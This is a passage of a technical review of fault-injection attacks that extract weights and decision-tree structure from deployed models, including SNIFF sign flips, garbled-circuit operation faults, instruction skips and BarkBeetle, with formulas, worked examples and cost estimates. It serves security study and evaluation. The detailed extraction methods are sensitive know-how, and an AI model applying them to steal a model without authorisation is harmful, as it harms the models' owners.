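These figures make the attack look more effective than it was. Ren stored each weight in 12 bits, three of which represent whole numbers from 1 to 7. Most of the weights were between −1 and 1, so those three bits were nearly always 0, as the attack assumed. If half of the remaining nine bits were 0, an attacker could get 62.5% of all the bits right by guessing 0 for every one, without injecting any faults. Excluding the three whole-number bits, the attack recovered about 75% of the iris network's bits and 72% of the wine network's.

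Accuracy also gives much less information than scores, and Ren measured it on only half of each data set (75 flowers and 89 wines). Some faults correct mistakes, so accuracy can stay the same when labels change. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) simulates bit-flips in an 8-bit digit-reading network and finds that corrections by some flips offset almost 40% of the errors caused by others.

A visible drop in accuracy correctly identifies a 1, so with perfect faults, all of Ren's errors are ones recovered as zeros. The recovered weights are therefore the victim's weights with every silent bit set to 0 at once. None of these changes lowered accuracy by itself, and no single fault of any kind brought the wine network's accuracy below 93%. But setting all the silent bits to 0 together reduced accuracy to 71.7% for the wine network and 73.5% for the iris network, compared with 95% to 99% for the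 victims.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can thus do a lot of damage together, just as skipping two duplicate filters can. Ren's figures for recovered parameters cover only the weights, so missing biases may account for part of the loss. Still, an attacker probably can't safely treat all silent bits as unimportant, at least when watching only accuracy on a few dozen examples.

Ren also simulated faults that sometimes fail:

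| Faults that succeed | Recovered iris network | Recovered wine network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.5% | 71.7% |
| 90% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 80% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| 70% | 50.8% | 56.0% |
| No attack | 50.1% | 22.0% |

The last row appears to show untrained networks with random weights. At a success rate of 70%, the recovered iris network is hardly better than these. When a fault fails, the attacker assumes the bit is 0, which adds an error only if the bit is a 1 that a successful fault would have revealed.

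The recovered weights were more useful as a starting point for training. Whether all the faults succeeded or only 90% did, the iris network needed five passes through the attacker's data, compared with 35 from a random start. This saves little time, because a network with 70 weights trains almost instantly anyway.

Failed faults are the easier problem because the attacker can repeat them. If a fault succeeds 70% of the time, three independent attempts all fail in 2.7% of cases. Repetition does not help when the fault succeeds but changing the weight has no visible effect on the output for that input. The attacker then needs a different input or a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

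## Solving for exact weights from faulted outputs

Ren could observe only whether accuracy fell. An attacker who sees the network's scores can measure how far they move, and near the output this can be enough to calculate the weight the fault disturbed. *SNIFF*, short for "sign bit flip fault", was the first attack to extract weights this way. The attacker reverses the sign of one number inside the network and compares the scores before and after. Each fault gives the value of one weight, whether or not that weight is important, so the attacker doesn't need to rank the weights.

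### Reversing the sign of one product

The victim is a network built by transfer learning. Its developer took a large image network that someone else had trained and published, replaced the last layer, and trained only the new one. The attacker has legally bought a few copies of the device and knows every layer except the last, so they can calculate the last layer's inputs for any picture.

Call these numbers I₁ to Iₙ, and suppose the last layer has m neurons, one per class. Neuron j computes the logit

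yⱼ = bⱼ + I₁w₁ⱼ + I₂w₂ⱼ + … + Iₙwₙⱼ

A function called softmax turns the logits into scores that add up to 1:

zⱼ = e^(yⱼ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + … + e^(yₘ))

If B is the sum of the exponentials for all classes except j, this can be rewritten as

1/zⱼ − 1 = B / e^(yⱼ)

Now a fault reverses the sign of one product, Iᵢwᵢⱼ. The logit yⱼ falls by twice that product, while B stays the same because no other neuron uses it. Let z̃ⱼ be the score after the fault. Dividing the faulted version of the last equation by the correct one removes B, which the attacker doesn't know:

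(1/z̃ⱼ − 1) / (1/zⱼ − 1) = e^(2Iᵢwᵢⱼ)

Taking the logarithm gives the weight:

wᵢⱼ = ln[(1/z̃ⱼ − 1) / (1/zⱼ − 1)] / (2Iᵢ)

For example, let a neuron receive the inputs 2 and 1, with weights 0.3 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1. Its logit is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Two other classes have logits of 0. The fault hits the first product and turns 0.6 into −0.6:

| Run | Logit | Score z | 1/z − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
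| Correct | 0.3 | 0.4030 | 1.4816 |
| Faulted | −0.9 | 0.1689 | 4.9192 |

The ratio of the last two numbers is 3.320, and its logarithm is 1.2. Dividing by 2 × 2 gives 0.3, the correct weight. The same formula, with Iᵢ replaced by 1, recovers a bias if the fault reverses the bias's sign.

The input Iᵢ must not be zero, since the product would then be zero whatever the weight. The attacker can run the public layers on their own computer to find a picture that makes Iᵢ nonzero. The fault must also affect only one neuron. Reversing the sign of either the weight or the product works, but a fault in the previous layer's output would reach all m neurons and change B.

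### Number of faults and size of the errors

Recovering all the weights takes mn faults and 2mn runs, one correct and one faulted run per weight. The biases take another m faults and 2m runs. Fewer runs can be enough, because one correct run can be reused for every fault injected on the same image.

The researchers tested the method on eleven well-known image networks whose last layer they had retrained on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit numbers, the recovered weights were off by at most 10⁻¹³, an error they attribute to the software's precision rather than to the method. Most attackers would need far less precision, since a copy whose parameters were correct to two decimal places had the same test accuracy as the original in these experiments.

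All of these faults were simulated in Keras, a software library for neural networks. The only physical measurement was a recording of a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions while it ran a small network. The recording showed individual multiplications, which suggests that an attacker could find the right moment to inject a fault. It did not show that the fault would reverse a sign without changing anything else. For ResNet-50, whose last layer has 2,048 inputs and ten neurons, the attack needs 20,490 faults. If only 2% of injections succeeded, the attack would take about a million attempts, and the attacker would have to recognise which ones had worked.

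The attack also depends on how the chip stores numbers. A floating-point number has a separate sign bit, so flipping that bit turns 0.3 into −0.3. The 8-bit integers common on microcontrollers have no separate sign bit, and flipping their most significant bit always moves the weight by 128. The logit therefore changes by the same amount for every weight. The direction of the change tells the attacker the weight's sign, as in the safe-error attack, but not its value.

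Coarse scores also limit the attack. Suppose the device in the example reports whole numbers from 0 to 127. The two scores become 51 and 21, and the formula gives 0.305 instead of 0.3, which is still quite good. But a weight of 0.01 on an input of 1 would move the score only from 51.2 to 50.6. Both round to 51, so the attacker would calculate a weight of 0. Uncertain predictions should help, as they do in the safe-error attack.

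### What the same attacker could learn without faults

The assumptions behind SNIFF are so generous that the attacker hardly needs the faults. If the inputs to the last layer are known and the device reports every class's score, an ordinary run already gives equations for the weights. For two classes j and k,

ln(zⱼ/zₖ) = (bⱼ − bₖ) + I₁(w₁ⱼ − w₁ₖ) + … + Iₙ(wₙⱼ − wₙₖ)

The unknowns are n differences between weights and one between biases. Runs on n + 1 sufficiently different pictures are enough to solve for them, and the same runs serve for every pair of classes. With ten classes, the numbers compare as follows:

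| Network | Inputs to the last layer | Faults needed by SNIFF | Ordinary runs needed for the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 1,024 | 10,250 | 1,025 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 20,490 | 2,049 |
| AlexNet | 9,216 | 92,170 | 9,217 |
| VGG-16 | 25,088 | 250,890 | 25,089 |

The scores depend only on the differences between the weights. Adding 5 to every weight on an input of 2 would raise all the logits by 10 and leave every score unchanged. A copy with the right differences is therefore functionally equivalent to the victim, including on adversarial examples.

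The faults reveal the actual value of each weight, which ordinary outputs cannot reveal. SNIFF is right to call this exact extraction, but it is hard to see who would inject tens of thousands of faults to achieve it. One possibility is an attacker who wants to know the stored bits so they can plan further faults.

Rounding also complicates the fault-free calculation. An attacker with 8-bit scores would need more than n + 1 pictures, but would not need to build a laser bench.

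### Weights from uncontrolled bit-flips

SNIFF requires a fault that reverses exactly one sign, and electromagnetic pulses are rarely that precise. Mun, Huh and Han released code and data for an attack on neural networks in *Fault Injection Attack Against Deep Neural Network* (2025), and their 2026 article in *Connection Science* has "random bits-flip model" in its title. Hommes and colleagues report that the attack uses electromagnetic pulses to extract weights and biases from the output layer of a network on an 8-bit microcontroller. They classify the faults as data corruption, meaning the attacker does not control how the data change. They do not report the attack's success rate or how it calculates a weight from a faulted output.

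In principle, uncontrolled faults can expose a weight. As an invented example, suppose each pulse flips one random bit of an 8-bit weight, and the attacker knows the weight's input and sees the logits. Dividing the change in the logit by the input gives the change in the weight. If the weight is 51 and the pulse flips the bit that counts for 4, the weight rises by 4, so the attacker learns that this bit was 0. If the bit had been 1, the weight would have fallen by 4. Hitting all eight bits at least once takes about 22 random flips on average.

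An attacker could eventually recover a weight even if each fault replaced it with a random value. A signed 8-bit value lies between -128 and 127, so a weight of 51 can rise by at most 76 and fall by at most 179. The attacker records the largest rise and fall over many faults and rules out any weight that could not have changed by those amounts. After 50 replacements, about ten values remain possible on average.

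This reasoning assumes that every pulse hits the same weight, and ensuring that may be harder than doing the arithmetic. If a pulse sometimes hits a neighbouring weight or the running sum, the changes no longer all come from altering one number. Mun and colleagues may also use a different calculation.

### Changing an operation in a garbled circuit

Some networks run on a user's device in a form designed to hide the weights from the user. One method is the garbled circuit, in which the model's owner replaces every bit with a random-looking label and encrypts the truth table of each logic gate. The device evaluates the gates using only the labels, and the user can decode nothing except the final output.

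In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues make the processor carry out the wrong operation, since the operations are not secret. A fault in the data would be of little use here because the user can't set a label to a known value. Their user knows the network's architecture and the processor's layout, and the network has no biases.

The user begins by giving the network an input of all zeros. Without biases, every sum in the network is then zero, and so is the output. Multiplication in such a circuit starts with the AND operation, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. The fault replaces it with XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ:

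| Weight bit | Input bit | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With an input of 0, AND always gives 0 and XOR gives the weight bit. The neuron's other weights still pass through a normal AND and contribute nothing, so a fault in the last layer makes the output equal to the chosen weight. The user decodes it as usual, without having to break the encryption.

A weight in an earlier layer affects the output only through the layers that follow. Suppose a hidden neuron has a weight of −0.5 and connects to the output with a weight of 0.4, which the user has already recovered. After the XOR fault, the neuron's sum is −0.5. ReLU would turn any negative sum into 0, so every negative weight would produce the same output.

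The user therefore needs a second fault, in ReLU. The program computes ReLU by combining the sum with 1 − s, where s is 1 if the sum is negative and 0 otherwise. If the processor performs OR instead of the subtraction, the result is 1 in both cases and ReLU passes the sum on unchanged. The output is then −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the weight. The user has to work backwards from the last layer because each step requires the later weights.

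Each run gives one weight, so the number of runs equals the number of weights. The number of faults is also proportional to it in a network of a given depth, since every weight in a layer needs the same set of changes. Hashemi and colleagues list these totals:

| Inputs, neurons in each hidden layer, outputs | Weights, and runs needed | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 200,832 |
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 50,208 |
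| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 610 |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 620 | 1,820 |

In the first network, each of the 100,352 weights in the hidden layer requires two faults and each of the 128 in the last layer requires one. The totals for the two deeper networks do not match the researchers' formula, which gives 1,210 and 3,620. By that formula, the number of faults per weight grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so the researchers' statement that the attack's complexity does not depend on depth can be true only of the number of runs.

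For the largest network, the fault attack needs about a thirtieth of the queries used by a fault-free mathematical attack on an unprotected network of the same size. This comparison slightly overstates the fault attack's advantage, since the mathematical attack required no laser.

The physical experiment tested only a small part of the method. Hashemi and colleagues ran the processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure, and used a laser to change AND to XOR in the last layer. The codes for the two operations differ by one bit. They confirmed that the intended bit had flipped, that the processor produced the expected wrong result, and that the program then continued correctly.

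Turning a subtraction into OR requires three bits to flip together, and the researchers only simulated this fault. In their simulation, a hidden neuron with five weights of −1 and five inputs of 1 output −5 instead of 0. They showed that the individual steps work but did not show that an attacker can steal a whole network. Biases would also complicate the attack, because the hidden neurons would no longer output zero for a blank input.

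Standard protections against cheating do not stop the attack. In one of them, the user opens a random selection of the owner's circuits to check that they are correct. This does not help because the circuits are correct, but the user's processor evaluates them wrongly. The owner might still notice a user who requests 100,480 circuits, since a garbled circuit is safe to use only once and the owner must prepare a new one for every run.

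### Calculating weights from skips

A sign flip or a changed operation takes close control of individual bits, whereas an instruction skip needs less. If a clean skip leaves out one product in the last layer and the attacker sees the logits, the missing product is simply the difference between the two runs:

wᵢⱼ = (yⱼ before the skip − yⱼ after it) / Iᵢ

In the example with inputs of 2 and 1, the skip lowers the logit from 0.3 to −0.3, and dividing the drop of 0.6 by the input of 2 gives the weight, 0.3. SNIFF's formula also works for skips with softmax scores, except that the attacker divides by Iᵢ instead of 2Iᵢ. Skips can therefore give exact weights with the same number of faults as sign flips.

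A skip also works with 8-bit integers, where the sign flip fails, but rounding again limits how precisely the weight can be recovered. Suppose a weight of 51 has an input of 100, and the chip divides the sum by 128 before it stores the logit. The missing product of 5,100 lowers the logit by 39 or 40. If the logit falls by 40, the weight could be 50, 51 or 52, and a second picture with a different input to that weight can narrow the range.

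An attacker can still recover the weight if the skip leaves a constant r in place of the product. The logit then falls by Iᵢwᵢⱼ − r, and two pictures with different inputs are enough to solve for both wᵢⱼ and r. For example, falls of 0.1 and 0.4 with inputs of 1 and 2 give a weight of 0.3 and an r of 0.2. More pictures would reveal a fault that behaves differently each time, because the falls would not lie on a straight line when plotted against the inputs.

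The value that a real fault leaves in the register may not be constant. Hommes and colleagues found that disturbing a load could leave a zero, which would remove the product completely, but other pulses left part of a memory address or of an instruction's code. The address changed predictably from one pixel to the next, so an attacker who knew it could perhaps correct for it.

One instruction may also handle more than one product. The convolution instruction that Hommes and colleagues studied multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds both products to the sum, so skipping it gives one equation with two unknown weights. A second picture provides another equation. If the falls are 0.2 for inputs of 2 and 1, and −0.9 for inputs of 1 and 3, then

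2w₁ + w₂ = 0.2

w₁ + 3w₂ = −0.9

and the weights are 0.3 and −0.4. The attacker still needs about one faulted run per weight.

As with SNIFF, this has little practical value when the attacker knows all the earlier layers, because n + 1 ordinary runs give the same weights. Skips are more useful when the earlier layers are secret, and skipping a whole neuron is then better.

Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer outputs 2 and connects to three classes with weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. If a skip forces its output to zero, the three logits change by −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0. An attacker who doesn't know the output was 2 still learns that the weights are in the ratio 3 : −1 : 5. The attacker doesn't need the common factor in a ReLU network, because a copy can compensate for it by rescaling the neuron's incoming weights and bias.

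In the network that Gaine and colleagues attacked, perfectly skipping each of the 24 hidden neurons would therefore reveal all 240 weights between them and the ten output neurons, up to one unknown scale factor per hidden neuron. This would take 24 faulted runs if one picture activates every hidden neuron, and more if ReLU sets some of them to zero. The researchers did not try this. For extraction, forcing a neuron's output to zero would work better than the more damaging fault they tested on the chip.

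The calculation is more likely to fail deeper in the network. Suppose a hidden neuron has a sum of 0.3, and raising its output by 1 raises a logit by 0.5. Skipping a product of 0.6 should lower the logit by 0.3. But the neuron's sum becomes −0.3, ReLU sets the output to zero, and the logit falls by only 0.15. The attacker would calculate half the true weight. Letting negative sums through would prevent the error, but would require a second fault in the same run. The attacker would also need to know how much the neuron affects the logit, which depends on all the later layers.

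The parameters of a filter in the first convolutional layer are even harder to solve for. In the network of Gaine and colleagues, each filter's ten parameters act at 784 positions, and the results pass through every later layer. Gaine and colleagues measured only accuracy, whereas logits would give the attacker ten numbers per picture to fit a model to. If skipping one filter lowers accuracy by 20 points and skipping another lowers it by two, the attacker learns that the first matters more, but many sets of ten parameters could cause the same drops.

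## Forcing branches in decision trees: BarkBeetle

Faults are much easier to interpret in a decision tree than in a neural network. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests. Each test compares one feature (one of the input's numbers) with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output.

In *BarkBeetle* (2025), Wang, Sander and colleagues use faults to force the outcomes of individual tests. This reveals the order of the tests as well as their thresholds. They also count how many fewer queries this attack needs than one without faults.

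BarkBeetle assumes an attacker who can query the device without limit and knows the range of each feature. The attacker can also use side effects, such as running time or power consumption, to work out how many tests an input goes through and when each one runs.

### A tree with three tests

Suppose a tree has two features, x and y, which are whole numbers from 0 to 15:

```
Test 1: is x < 12?            no: output D
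    yes: Test 2: is y < 6?        no: output C
        yes: Test 3: is x < 5?        no: output B
            yes: output A
```

The attacker starts with x = 0 and y = 0, which gives A after three tests, and then works out the tests on that path:

1. Raising x to 15 changes the output to D, so at least one test uses x. Forcing test 1 to "yes" changes D to B, so test 1 uses x. Because the output is B and not A, a later test must use x too.
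2. With x back at 0, raising y to 15 gives C. Forcing test 1 changes nothing, while forcing test 2 brings back A, so only test 2 uses y. Four ordinary runs, each halving the remaining range, put its threshold at 6.
3. With y back at 0, four more ordinary runs show that A first disappears at x = 5. At that value, forcing test 3 brings back A, so test 3 is "x < 5".
4. The attacker keeps forcing test 3 to "yes" and looks for the next value of x at which A disappears. Three faulted runs find it at 12, which must be the threshold of test 1.

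This is why the attack works from the leaves upwards. Once the attacker knows the lowest test that uses x, they can force it to remove its influence and then find the next test above it. Here, ordinary queries would have found the threshold 12 with no more queries, because only output B lies between the two thresholds. In a larger tree, a branch with many more tests of x can lie between them, and forcing test 3 lets the search avoid that branch.

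The attack without faults comes from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. It starts at one leaf, varies one feature at a time to find every value at which the output changes, and repeats this from each new leaf. If the attacker never asks the same question twice, the two methods compare as follows:

| Purpose | Runs without faults | Runs with faults |
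|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 1 |
| Both thresholds for x, starting from A | 8 | 8 (3 of them faulted) |
| Threshold for y, starting from A | 5 | 5 |
| Finding which test uses which feature | 0 | 4 (all faulted) |
| Searching again from B, C and D | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 18 |

Without faults, the attacker finds "y < 6" once from A and again from B, because the outputs don't show that both leaves depend on the same test. Four faulted runs show that they do, and save ten ordinary runs. But if only half of the faults worked, the attacker would need an average of 14 faulted runs instead of seven, and the total would rise to 25.

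### Features that appear more than once

Both attackers get a copy that gives the right output for every x and y. The attacker who doesn't inject faults describes leaf A as "x < 5 and y < 6", which is correct but leaves out test 1, since any x below 5 is also below 12. BarkBeetle finds both tests of x on that path, because forcing test 3 makes test 1 the only one that still limits x.

Wang and colleagues treat repeated use of a feature as information about its importance. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, adds that repeated use can also leak information about the training data. Neither paper tests how well repetition matches importance. It is probably only a rough guide, because a feature that appears three times in a remote branch may affect one input in a hundred, while a feature that appears only once, at the top of the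 tree, affects every input.

Wang and colleagues use BarkBeetle's faults only to find features and thresholds. They could also use the faults to remove a test and measure the damage, which would be closer to how researchers measure the importance of units in a network.

The attack also takes more work when features repeat. In artificial trees with eight levels of tests, the number of faulted runs rose with the number of repeats. Total queries jumped with the first repeat and then grew slowly, because the attacker could reuse tests already recovered on other paths.

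### Query counts on public data

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 attack and ran both methods on the same five trees, which they had trained on public data. For BarkBeetle, they assumed that every fault works:

| Data | Leaves | Depth | Queries without faults | Queries with BarkBeetle | Of which faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 9 | 5 | 169 | 164 | 45 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 11 | 5 | 256 | 248 | 29 |
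| Medical charges | 50 | 10 | 2,541 | 1,718 | 311 |
| Bitcoin price | 147 | 11 | 11,460 | 4,092 | 831 |
| Appliance energy use | 158 | 17 | 10,342 | 5,355 | 329 |

The faults barely reduce the number of queries on the two small trees. On the larger ones, they reduce it by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8.

That is far less than the researchers' theoretical analysis promises. For a tree with m leaves, d features and h levels, where finding one threshold takes k queries, they give these worst cases, ignoring constant factors:

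without faults: m² × d × k

with BarkBeetle: m × d × (2h + k)

They conclude that BarkBeetle is at least ten times as efficient. But the m² in the first formula applies to a tree whose tests all use the same feature, so each search along that feature can run into every threshold. Real trees test several features, and on them the 2016 attack does much better than its worst case.

Both attacks also need to tell the leaves apart. This is easy when the output is a price or an amount of energy, because each leaf usually has its own number. The iris tree has nine leaves but only three species, and BarkBeetle could handle it because the paths to leaves with the same species had different lengths. When leaves look identical, an attacker can miss the test that separates them. In one of the 2016 experiments, a spam filter with 219 leaves gave only 78 distinguishable answers, and the copy agreed with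 it on 87% of test emails.

Attackers can learn a tree's structure from some online services without injecting faults. A few services accept incomplete inputs and return an answer from the test where the missing feature was needed. With such queries, Tramèr and colleagues copied a 49-leaf tree for medical costs in 1,788 queries instead of 5,966. BarkBeetle needed 1,718, only slightly fewer, for a similar but not identical tree. Wang and colleagues left incomplete queries out of their comparison because few services allow them. Other services explain a decision by giving the nearest input that would have changed it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses these explanations to build exact copies. A microcontroller is unlikely to accept incomplete inputs or explain its decisions, so faults are more useful there.

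### The cost of repeating glitches

To test the faults physically, Wang and colleagues ran the diabetes tree on an RP2350, a recent microcontroller, and disturbed it with voltage glitches. They produced all 29 faults that the attack needs, but this took 703 extra runs. These runs raise the total from 248 queries to 951, almost 700 more than the 256 that the attack without faults needs.

On average, each fault took about 25 attempts, a success rate of 4%. If F is the number of faulted runs and p is the share of attempts that work, the total becomes

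queries with perfect faults + F × (1/p − 1)

The diabetes tree is the only one they tested physically. Applying its rate to the others gives a rough idea of what they would cost:

| Data | Queries without faults | BarkBeetle at 25 attempts per fault | Success rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 169 | about 1,300 | 90% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 256 | 951 (measured) | 78% |
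| Medical charges | 2,541 | about 9,300 | 27% |
| Bitcoin price | 11,460 | about 24,000 | 10% |
| Appliance energy use | 10,342 | about 13,000 | 6% |

At this rate, BarkBeetle takes more effort than ordinary queries for all five trees. The gap is smallest for the appliance tree because it needs few faults per query saved.

The success rate could be quite different on another chip. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) lists voltage glitches that worked 0.4% to 0.6% of the time on one processor and 15% to 23% of the time on another. At 15%, BarkBeetle would still save queries on the two largest trees. Wang and colleagues expect lasers or electromagnetic pulses to bring the number of queries closer to the ideal, but they did not try either.

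The 4% is also partly due to preparation. The extra runs include the search for glitch settings that worked, so later faults on the same device might succeed more often. But the researchers had practised on a similar tree to narrow the search, and they had switched off the chip's glitch detection. The RP2350 has dedicated hardware against fault injection, though Muench, Cullen and colleagues show in *Security through Transparency* that attackers can still inject faults into it.

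A thief would also find it harder to recognise a successful glitch than the researchers did, because they had the tree and could check what each fault should do. If the output doesn't change, a thief can't tell whether the glitch missed or the test was already going the forced way, as when the attacker forced test 1 in the example with y = 15. If glitches work 4% of the time, the thief needs about 74 unchanged outputs in a row to be 95% sure that at least one glitch worked. Many of BarkBeetle's faults leave the output unchanged, because the attack tries one test after another until the output changes.

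Wang and colleagues put the total computing time at about half a millisecond, which makes the overhead look trivial, but this counts only the time the processor spends running the tree. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) points out that the device may also need a reset after a failed glitch. Still, 951 runs are not many for someone who has the device. The failed glitches do little to protect the tree, but they remove the main reason to prefer faults over ordinary queries, unless the attacker wants the order of the tests.

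### Watching the branches instead

An attacker who can see the result of each test doesn't need to force any branches. In the example tree, such an attacker needs only 14 ordinary runs. A single run with x = 7 and y = 0 shows that test 1 gives "yes" and test 3 gives "no", which narrows both thresholds for x.

Sander and colleagues use this kind of attack on servers, where the tree runs in a protected area of the processor and the attacker controls the operating system or the software that manages virtual machines. For a tree with the same number of features, leaves and levels as BarkBeetle's appliance tree, they needed 4,090 queries, compared with 28,088 for the 2016 attack. They therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of almost seven, compared with 1.9 for BarkBeetle. The absolute query counts aren't comparable because the two teams searched for thresholds with different precision.

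BarkBeetle already assumes that the attacker can see when each test starts and ends. Wang and colleagues mention that "yes" and "no" branches may take slightly different amounts of time. If an attacker can measure that difference for each test, they don't need to inject faults.

### From trees to neural networks

BarkBeetle depends on each input following a single path through the tree. In the appliance tree, an input goes through at most 17 of the 157 tests. Reversing the result of any test on that path always sends the input to a different leaf, and the output changes unless both leaves hold the same value. A neural network uses many units for every input, so skipping one often doesn't change the label.

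BarkBeetle is harder to apply when several trees contribute to a decision. Many practical systems add up or average the outputs of dozens of trees, and Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the attack directly to two common kinds of these systems because only the combined result is visible. They suggest that an attacker might still calculate individual values from how faults change that result, much as SNIFF calculates weights in a network's last layer.

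The search for thresholds doesn't carry over well to neural networks either. In a tree, each threshold is a fixed number for a single feature, so the attacker can find it by changing that feature alone. A ReLU neuron has something like a threshold, at the point where its weighted sum rises above zero, but the value of any one input at which this happens depends on the other inputs.

Networks also reveal more than trees in ordinary use. A tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, while a network's scores change gradually, so every answer provides an equation for the weights. Tramèr and colleagues needed about five queries per parameter to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports 66 to 317 queries per parameter for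 the group's attack on trees, which in practice means per leaf. Fault injection can therefore save more queries on a tree than on a small network whose scores are visible.

One technique that does carry over to neural networks is keeping one part of the model disabled while testing another. This would expose duplicate filters, but it requires two successful faults in the same run. If each fault succeeded independently at the 4% rate from the diabetes tree, only one run in 625 would give a usable result.

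## How much work knowing the important filters saves

BarkBeetle reports how many queries its method saves. Gaine and colleagues suggest that an attacker recover only the important filters, but they give no such count. The estimates below are calculated from the layer sizes of their network and do not appear in their paper. The attacker saves about 9% of the work by skipping unimportant filters only in the layer the researchers tested, and about 54% if half of the next layer's filters can also be skipped.

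### Where the parameters are

A filter in the first convolutional layer has 3 × 3 weights and a bias. A filter in the second layer takes all 32 channels as input, so it has 3 × 3 × 32 weights and a bias. Pooling then leaves 48 channels of 7 × 7 values, or 2,352 values in total, and each of the 24 neurons in the next layer has a weight for each value.

| Layer | Units | Parameters per unit | Total | Share of the network | Spared by ignoring one unit |
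|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 32 filters | 10 | 320 | 0.5% | 442 |
| Second convolutional | 48 filters | 289 | 13,872 | 19.6% | 1,465 |
| First fully connected | 24 neurons | 2,353 | 56,472 | 79.6% | 2,363 |
| Output | 10 neurons | 25 | 250 | 0.4% | None can be ignored |

The last column is larger than the number of parameters per unit because a copy without a filter also doesn't need the weights applied to that filter's output channel. Each first-layer filter has 10 parameters of its own and nine such weights in each of the 48 second-layer filters, so leaving it out saves 10 + 9 × 48 = 442 parameters.

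An attacker who ignores 15 of the 32 first-layer filters, as the early-exit curve suggests, does not have to extract 150 weights and biases in that layer and 6,480 weights in the next, a total of 6,630 parameters, or 9.3% of the network. Even an attacker who kept only one first-layer filter would skip just 19% of the parameters, so ranking the filters in this layer alone cannot save much work.

Ignoring half of the 48 second-layer filters saves far more work. The attacker can skip the filters' own 6,936 parameters and the 28,224 weights applied to their outputs, which together make up 49.6% of the network. Four fifths of this saving is in the fully connected layer, where each ignored filter makes 49 × 24 = 1,176 weights unnecessary.

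Doing both leaves 32,364 parameters, or 45.6%. The two savings add up to slightly more than the total reduction because both include the 3,240 weights that connect an ignored first-layer filter to an ignored second-layer filter. The fully connected layer holds 87% of the remaining parameters, and the attacker can shrink it further only by ignoring neurons. If half of the 24 neurons were also dispensable, 18,120 parameters would be left.

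Other networks spread their parameters more evenly. In the convolutional network that Hector and colleagues used for their simulations, the fully connected layer has only 11% of the 89,440 weights. An attacker who ignored half of the first layer's filters would have 16% fewer weights to extract, and ignoring half of the third layer's filters would leave 34% fewer.

### From parameters to days

The duration of a safe-error attack is the number of inputs times the number of bits times the time for one inference. With the 15 inputs and 0.15 seconds from the laser experiment by Hector and colleagues, each eight-bit parameter takes 15 × 8 × 0.15 = 18 seconds. They also suggest testing only the four leading bits of each weight, or only the most significant one:

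| What the attacker recovers | Parameters | All eight bits | Four leading bits | Most significant bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70,914 | 14.8 days | 7.4 days | 44 hours |
| All but 15 first-layer filters | 64,284 | 13.4 days | 6.7 days | 40 hours |
| All but 24 second-layer filters | 35,754 | 7.4 days | 3.7 days | 22 hours |
| All but both groups | 32,364 | 6.7 days | 3.4 days | 20 hours |

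Ranking the units takes very little time by comparison. The network has 104 units that an attacker might ignore, counting the 24 neurons but not the 10 outputs. Skipping each of them on 100 pictures takes 10,400 faulted inferences, or 26 minutes if every fault works. Testing one second-layer filter takes 15 seconds and saves over seven hours if the filter can be ignored.

Even under less favourable assumptions, the ranking takes much less time than the eight days the attacker hopes to save. With 780 pictures per unit, enough to detect a two-point drop in accuracy in the earlier example, it takes 3.4 hours. With 100 pictures per unit and faults that work only 4% of the time, it takes about 11 hours, if the attacker can tell which faults worked.

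Choosing fewer filters and choosing fewer bits are independent, so the savings multiply. Recovering one eighth of the bits in 45.6% of the parameters takes 0.456 × 0.125 = 5.7% of the full time, or 20 hours instead of 14.8 days.

Testing fewer bits helps the attacker more than ranking the filters does. Testing only the most significant bits removes 87.5% of the work without any ranking and gives the attacker some information about every filter. Ranking the filters as well saves only one more day. But an attacker who tests only the most significant bits can't use the rule for inferring that a bit is 1, so the signs are less reliable. An attacker who tests four bits can still use part of that rule.

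### How far to trust the estimate

The percentage savings are more reliable than the estimates in days, which depend on how many inputs the attack needs. Fifteen inputs were enough for a network with 620 parameters, but in simulation the convolutional network needed 150 inputs to reveal 80% of the most significant bits and 1,500 to reveal 90%. With 150 inputs, full recovery of the Fashion-MNIST network would take 148 days, or 67 if the attacker ignored both groups of filters. With 1,500 inputs, it would take about four years, or just under two if the attacker ignored them. An attacker could shorten all these times by not testing a bit again once it is proven to be 0.

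An inference would probably also take longer than 0.15 seconds, because Gaine and colleagues' network needs about three million multiplications per picture, compared with 600 for the network the timing came from. Slower inference would lengthen the ranking and the recovery by the same factor.

The larger saving depends on half of the second-layer filters being dispensable, which nobody has measured. Gaine and colleagues skipped filters only in the first layer. Pruning results from other networks make the assumption plausible, but those networks were usually much larger, and a layer with 48 filters may have less redundancy.

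It is also an assumption that a copy without these filters keeps its fidelity. The early-exit curve measures accuracy, not fidelity, and the skipped channels still held values from an earlier picture. The attacker would have to retrain the reduced copy on whatever pictures are available. DeepSteal shows that knowing part of the weights can be enough to make a good copy, but its known bits came from every layer and every filter.

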